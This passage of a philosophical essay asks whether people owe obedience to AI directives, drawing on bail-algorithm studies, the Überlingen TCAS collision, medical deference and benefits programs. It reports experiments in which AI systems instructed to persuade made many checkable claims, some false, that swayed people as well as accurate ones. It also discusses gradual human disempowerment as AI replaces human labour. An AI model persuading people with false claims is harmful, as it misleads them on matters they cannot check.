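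Judges became about 50% more likely to be lenient in these cases, relative to high-risk ones. Some of the change came from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk levels. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30–40% increase in leniency in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, where judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level.

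The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, but Albright suggests that judges responded to it because it reduced their liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. In Enoch's terms, the recommendation triggered a reason she already had to protect herself, and an anarchist can act on that reason as readily as anyone. But some judges may instead have thought they ought to follow an official recommendation, and the bail figures would look much the same either way.

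Other evidence suggests that judges worry about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Albright also cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which released half as many people after its software stopped recommending release. That result is harder to interpret because the agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time.

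None of these studies compares advice with an instruction. The Kentucky judges could reject the recommendation as freely as they could ignore the risk level. Researchers could test the difference directly by giving two groups the same output, telling one group that it was advice and the other that it was an instruction, and keeping the penalty for ignoring it the same. Otherwise, people might comply with the instruction only because they expected a worse punishment.

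Whether AI output is called advice may matter less than how managers and colleagues react. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a controlled experiment in which workers were penalized for rejecting AI recommendations even when they knew better. A worker in that position has a prudential reason to treat the advice as an order. Social pressure can also lead people to reject AI advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment with online workers, found that they accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when others could see how much they relied on them.

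Findings conflict on whether workers resist AI managers. In Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues' (2025) *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 382 people worked under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, without harming workers' motivation or sense of fairness. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to being judged by a machine. Abel, however, found that AI evaluation adversely affected workers, who considered it less fair and less transparent than human evaluation. Both experiments concern how people react to a machine's assessment of their work, which may not reliably predict whether they would follow its directions.

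### When the AI system also supplies the arguments

A bail score is just a number, so the judge has to find her own reasons for or against it. A chatbot can also explain its recommendation and answer objections. The user may still weigh the recommendation carefully, but most of the reasons she considers may come from the chatbot.

People seem to conform more to an AI system's answers when it gives even brief reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people a series of moral dilemmas. Some heard what they believed was an AI system choose answers that most people would reject, and others heard it add a sentence or two of justification. The voice was actually a recording played by a researcher. Participants conformed considerably more when they heard reasons, and almost as much as people on a video call where the researchers' accomplices, posing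 as participants, all gave the unpopular answer. The study is small, and the explanation of how conformity was calculated is hard to follow, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political. They offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues and prepare in advance.

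| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI systems' additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI system that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs. Without that restriction, it sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted.

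In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the AI system's advantage can't come simply from respect for machines, and nobody had to accept a duty to agree with it. By Wolff's standard, the participants look more like the mathematician who follows a colleague's proof than like someone obeying an order. But the mathematician can check the proof, whereas few people could check 37 claims during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants had to take most of the claims on trust, even if they felt they were making up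 their own minds.

Their trust didn't depend much on whether the claims were true. The proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Knowing more about the issue only slightly reduced the AI systems' advantage over people, from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

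A person's own verdict is therefore a weak check on an AI system's recommendation. A second opinion is useful because it may be right when the first is wrong. If a chatbot recommends a pension fund and also supplies the only figures its user has seen, a mistake in the figures will affect both the recommendation and her assessment of it. Thinking it over may make her more confident without making her any more likely to catch the mistake.

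The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a chatbot that someone asks for help often isn't arguing for a side. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and the participants were paid volunteers. The effects also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on donations. Fading matters less for a directive, though, because a person may already have acted on it, for example by buying the pension fund, before the effect fades.

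### What people think they owe

These studies measure what people do or what they come to believe about a question, so none establishes whether people think they owe obedience to an AI system or the institution using it. A judge who follows every recommendation may believe that the law requires it, or she may trust the score, fear criticism in the press or be short of time. She could also override half the recommendations and still think she has a duty to obey, but one that other considerations often outweigh.

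The studies also don't sort people by how they regard the output. The bail judges were all free to reject recommendations, but nobody recorded which of them considered the recommendations mere advice, so it is unknown whether someone who denies owing an AI system anything catches more of its mistakes than someone who thinks she should do as it says. To find out, researchers would have to ask people beforehand whether ignoring a harmless recommendation would wrong anyone or call for an apology, then see who rejected the bad recommendations and accepted the good ones.

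## Should people comply with AI directives without accepting a duty to obey them?

Someone who takes the anarchist's stance towards AI directives follows them when she has good enough reason to, but doesn't think she owes the system obedience. The studies of overriding don't show whether this attitude makes anyone better at catching a system's mistakes, so we have to judge it by the reasons people would act on, which vary a lot. A doctor may follow a program because it is accurate, while a pilot may follow an automated warning mainly because the pilot of another plane is following hers.

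### A doctor and a diagnostic program

Suppose a program that analyzes chest scans classifies a spot on a patient's lung as probably harmless and recommends another scan in six months instead of a biopsy. The doctor's main reason to follow the recommendation is that the program is right about such spots more often than she is. She still has to decide what to do with her own reading of the scan.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers two answers. The first, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that a reliable system's output should replace a user's own reasons for believing something. The argument for it is the one Raz gave for always following a better judge.

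Lange rejects this view because he thinks the usual objections to deferring completely to human experts apply even more strongly to AI. A doctor impressed by the program's record may assume it has already accounted for everything she knows. She may also find its mistakes harder to detect, because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a colleague might. And if the program gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who discards her own reasons has no others to replace them.

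Some of these objections don't apply to every system. A program that reports low confidence does signal doubt, and a chatbot can give many reasons, though the persuasion experiments suggest that those reasons may not help her notice a false claim.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason to be combined with the user's others. In practice she defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if

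- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- an equally reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The doctor should therefore think again if her patient is twelve and the developers tested the program only on adults, or if the program has been misreading images from the hospital's new scanner. She should also think again if a radiologist with an equally good record finds the spot suspicious, or if the patient once worked with asbestos and his file doesn't mention it.

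Despite its name, this rule is closer to Quigley's habit than to weighing everything each time, because the doctor defers unless one of the conditions is met. The last condition also looks too easy to meet. A doctor nearly always has information the program lacks, such as how tired the patient looks, and many of the bail judges made worse decisions by relying on extra facts that predicted little. The doctor should have some reason to think the missing fact matters to the diagnosis.

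Lange writes about what people should believe, but the doctor also has to decide what to do. She might accept the program's estimate that the spot has a 3% chance of being cancer and still offer a biopsy, because missing a cancer would be much worse than doing an unnecessary test. For a patient with a bleeding disorder, the same estimate might be a good reason to wait. Accuracy about lungs doesn't make the program an authority on how much risk a particular patient is willing to take.

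Someone can also follow a recommendation without believing the claims it is based on. A doctor in a clinical trial might follow the program's recommendations while privately doubting them, because otherwise the researchers couldn't find out how well the program works.

### A pilot and a collision warning

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner collided with a Boeing cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. Both planes carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. TCAS applied fixed rules rather than AI, and the pilots had to carry out its instructions themselves. But the accident shows what can happen when people have to choose between an automated directive and a human one.

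According to the official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), one air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes, which were flying at about 36,000 feet. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was covering two workstations and dealing with a delayed Airbus while the main telephone system was down. Technical work had also disabled a visual alarm that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

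| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS says to climb, but the crew starts to descend | TCAS says to descend, and the crew does |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
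| 8 | TCAS says to climb faster | |

When TCAS issued a command to climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and later repeated that the command was to climb, but he had no official role on this flight and the captain didn't change his mind. The controller didn't know what commands TCAS had issued to either crew. He had turned his attention back to the Airbus and missed the Boeing crew's radio message. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the other plane was on their right, when it was on their left.

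Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. TCAS had given the planes opposite instructions, so they would have moved apart if the Tupolev had climbed. The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would probably have passed safely underneath if the Boeing had stayed where it was. Each crew followed a directive that made sense by itself, so both planes descended.

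The rules at the time were unclear about which directive took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual treated keeping a lookout and following the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but another passage prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. The investigators found it understandable that the captain thought he was right to follow the controller. He may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other plane a complementary instruction.

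BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it, and that pilots have no better basis for a decision once they receive a TCAS instruction to climb or descend. The two planes were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, so neither crew could reliably judge the other plane's height by eye until the last few seconds. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, published on a pilot's website, says ICAO now agrees that pilots should follow TCAS over air traffic control.

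A pilot therefore has a very strong reason not to weigh a TCAS instruction against her own impressions or the controller's instructions. On Raz's view, TCAS might even have authority over her, as the wildfire program might over drivers. But if she has a duty to comply, she owes it to the people in the two planes, not to TCAS. If she went the wrong way and narrowly missed the other plane, its crew could rightly complain that she had endangered them.

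She may also have promised her employer to follow the rule. An anarchist can accept both duties and still deny that the rule binds her merely because ICAO or a government issued it. She has good reason to want such a rule, because it lets her predict what the other crew will do.

This allows some exceptions. The instruction in the Boeing crew's training manual was to follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the plane or the pilots could see for certain that another course was safer. If descending would take the pilot into a mountain, she shouldn't descend. But a controller's contrary instruction isn't enough reason to depart from TCAS, because he may not know what instruction the other plane has received from it.

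### An employee and a shift assigned by software

Suppose a supermarket's scheduling software assigns a worker to close the shop at eleven at night and open it at six the next morning. Like the warehouse worker with the headset, she normally owes it to her employer to turn up. She presumably needs the money, and a colleague who has been restocking shelves all night may be waiting for her to take over.

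If her employer promised her eleven hours between shifts, she has no duty to accept this one, though she should tell a manager promptly so that someone can cover it. If she is too tired to drive a forklift safely, the danger to her colleagues is reason enough to refuse even a shift her contract allows. But missing a film with friends usually isn't reason enough, because she agreed to a job with some inconvenient hours.

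The software's accuracy matters less here than it did for the doctor. The software may correctly predict that the shop will be busy at six, which gives the manager a reason to want someone at the till, but the prediction doesn't show that this employee should be the one to work.

Lazar holds that power exercised through algorithms can be proper if it serves justified ends and people with the authority to use it follow legitimate procedures. The supermarket may meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose the software gives the worst shifts to anyone who has recently been ill, and no manager can explain or change its decisions. The worker may still have reason to turn up, because her colleague is waiting, but she and the other workers also have good reason to demand a different system.

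If the software offers fewer hours to people who turn down shifts, refusing may leave her unable to pay rent. Complying would then show very little about whether she thinks the shift is fair.

### An official and a benefits decision

Suppose a benefits office tells its officials to apply the decisions of a program that checks whether claimants have met their obligations. The program stops a man's payments because he missed an appointment, but the official handling his case knows he was in hospital.

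She has some good reasons to apply the program's decisions in general. She accepted a job that includes doing so, and the program may treat similar claimants more equally than officials would, who can favour people they like. But her decision mostly affects the claimant. Her promise to her employer can't release her from what she owes the claimant, just as a promise to a friend wouldn't entitle her to take the claimant's money.

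She can also believe that the program is probably right and still have good reason not to apply its decision yet. Suppose she can delay a decision for a week while someone checks it, and that wrongly stopping a payment does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying someone for an extra week. If the check itself costs nothing, she should delay whenever the chance of a mistake is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. She should therefore delay even if she is 90% sure that the program is right.

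If the office doesn't allow delays, she should report the error and press her manager to correct it. If the man would otherwise go without food or medicine, she may be justified in refusing to process the decision, even at some risk to her job. But if she only thought that benefits were too low, paying extra to whoever happened to reach her desk would be unfair to claimants at other desks, and she could campaign for higher benefits instead.

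### What the stance gets right

In all four cases, we can explain why someone should comply without supposing that a machine has a right to anything. People owe the duties to patients, passengers, claimants, colleagues and employers. They can therefore decide what to do without settling whether a machine could ever have authority. They are also more likely to take a complaint to someone who can act on it, such as the manager who can change the supermarket's schedule.

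The stance also lets people respond to how reliable a system is. A doctor can defer to a program about lung cancer but not about skin cancer, and can stop deferring if an update makes the program worse. This is an advantage only over the view that people should keep obeying a system because of its official status. A follower of Raz would say much the same about the doctor, because on Raz's view a program loses any authority it had once following it no longer helps people act on the reasons they have.

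Finally, people who comply with a system without accepting a duty to obey it can stop when they no longer have reason to comply. Someone who deletes a fitness app doesn't owe it an explanation. The worker and the official are much less free to stop, so to take this stance they would need protections, such as a right to question a decision without losing pay.

### Does weighing do more harm than good?

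The most obvious objection is that people who feel free to reject a directive will often reject it wrongly, as most of the bail judges did. At Überlingen, rules that left room for the pilots' best judgement contributed to 71 deaths. If a system's decisions are better than its users', teaching users that they must obey may seem safer.

But an anarchist doesn't have to decide afresh each time, any more than she does at every red light. A pilot can decide on the ground always to follow TCAS except in a few specified circumstances, and not reopen the question in the air. Simmons's advice to decide case by case is more sensible if a "case" can be a whole policy like this one. It would be terrible advice if it required a pilot with 36 seconds to avoid a collision to weigh all the reasons in the cockpit.

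Passengers would be right to think a pilot less dependable if she thought she could ignore TCAS whenever she liked. But the anarchist can think that the pilot has as strict a duty to comply as anyone could want, provided that she owes it to the people whose lives depend on her.

Firm rules don't completely solve the problem of bad judgement, because people can also be wrong about which rules to adopt. An overconfident doctor may decide that the program is useful only for beginners. Her hospital could reasonably require her to follow it in certain cases, or to get a colleague's agreement before rejecting it.

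Following firm rules makes the stance less distinctive. An anarchist pilot who always follows TCAS behaves just like a pilot who believes she has a duty to obey it. They might act differently if the crews of all nearby planes had a better device and had agreed to use it, but the official rule still named TCAS. The anarchist would see a strong case for following the better device, while the other pilot would have to weigh that case against a duty to obey TCAS. This situation might never arise, and a sensible authority would change the rule before it did.

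### When the freedom to refuse exists only in name

A doctor may say she is free to reject an AI program's readings, yet never look carefully at a scan before seeing what the program recommends. After several years, she may no longer be able to read a difficult scan by herself. She would have lost the ability to tell when she shouldn't follow the program, even though she never believed she had a duty to obey it.

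Lange thinks the total evidence view reduces this risk because experts have to stay active enough to notice when deference is unjustified. This is only partly convincing, because his rule tells the doctor to defer unless she notices a problem, and she could follow it for months without practising the skill needed to notice one. Her hospital could help by having her read some scans before she sees the program's answers. This would take time, and it might not improve many diagnoses if her readings were usually worse, but it would keep her in practice and show whether she could spot the program's mistakes.

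People can also notice a problem and be unable to do anything about it. The Tupolev's copilot had relevant knowledge and spoke up for the automated instruction over the human one, but the captain had already decided. Although the copilot was defending an automated instruction, an official who thinks a program is wrong can face the same difficulty. Telling officials that they needn't obey a program won't help much if their managers treat every objection as misconduct.

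What would make a person stop complying therefore matters. If the doctor would reconsider after learning that the program had misread a dozen similar scans, she is still judging it to some extent, even if she follows it every day. But if only a manager's order would make her stop, her denial of a duty to obey has little practical importance.

### What happens when millions comply

Even if each person has good reasons to follow an AI system, the combined effect may be bad. Suppose each of 1,000 benefits offices has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. If their officials interpret the rule independently, about 50 offices will get it wrong, and claimants there can point to the other 950. If all the offices use one program with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will get it wrong. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but if the program misreads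 the rule, claimants will have no correct office to point to.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a larger danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests fairly well partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, and even basic functions such as keeping order rely mostly on voluntary compliance. Officials use discretion in applying the law, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems do most of this work, a government will have less need to care what people want.

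This could happen without any AI system seizing power. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Human beings might remain sovereign in name, with politicians still formally making decisions but asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

States that live on oil revenue give this argument some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become more independent of their citizens because they don't need the citizens' taxes. This suggests that governments may neglect people they don't depend on, but it doesn't show to what extent or how quickly AI would have the same effect.

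The benefits office shows why weighing one's own reasons may not prevent this. If the program usually decides better than the official, she has good reason to apply most of its decisions. Her doing so makes no noticeable difference to how much influence people have over their government, just as one person's taxes make no noticeable difference in a large country. But if every official does the same and the office gradually stops employing people who could decide without the program, eventually nobody will be there to notice that a claimant was in hospital.

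An anarchist who considers only the effects of her own choice would miss this. She could instead appeal to the general duty to promote justice, which gives people reason to support shared rules, such as a rule that officials decide a certain share of cases themselves, even where the program is more accurate. But under that rule, some claimants would get worse decisions so that others could keep a check on the government.

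This danger is unusual because, while Wolff's de facto state depends on its subjects' belief in its authority, an AI system would not need that belief or any threats to influence what people did as much as many governments do. Millions of people could follow its directives as advice without thinking it had a right to their obedience.

This leaves the philosophical anarchist without one of her usual arguments. She can try to weaken a de facto state by persuading people that it has no right to rule them. Telling people the same about an AI system will change little if they never thought it had such a right and follow it because it is convenient or usually correct.

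But the belief might develop later. Wolff observes that people often accept authority because things have always been done a certain way, and that the sight of a uniform can make them feel that the wearer has a right to be obeyed. People who had followed a government's AI system all their lives might come to feel that it has this right too. This is speculative, but it is a reason to keep saying that the system has no right to obedience, even while most people agree.

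In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says that accounts like that of Kulveit et al. describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the social reactions that could slow or reverse them. How people respond to AI will depend on what they think it is doing to them, and they may form movements against it or come into serious conflict over it. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists, and he calls this a "social singularity".

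He is right that a forecast shouldn't assume people will do nothing. People who today follow a benefits program because it seems fair might refuse to use it after a scandal. But the charge that gradual scenarios ignore resistance is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and protest, and argue that AI could make them less effective. If a program can run the benefits office alone, the officials there can still strike, but the government will have little reason to give in.

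Jedlička relies mainly on social theory and historical comparisons, which he offers to illustrate recurring patterns, not to show that AI will follow any particular precedent. They make resistance plausible but don't show that it would succeed. Resistance would be more likely to succeed if it began while institutions still needed the people resisting and enough of those people could still do the work without the system.
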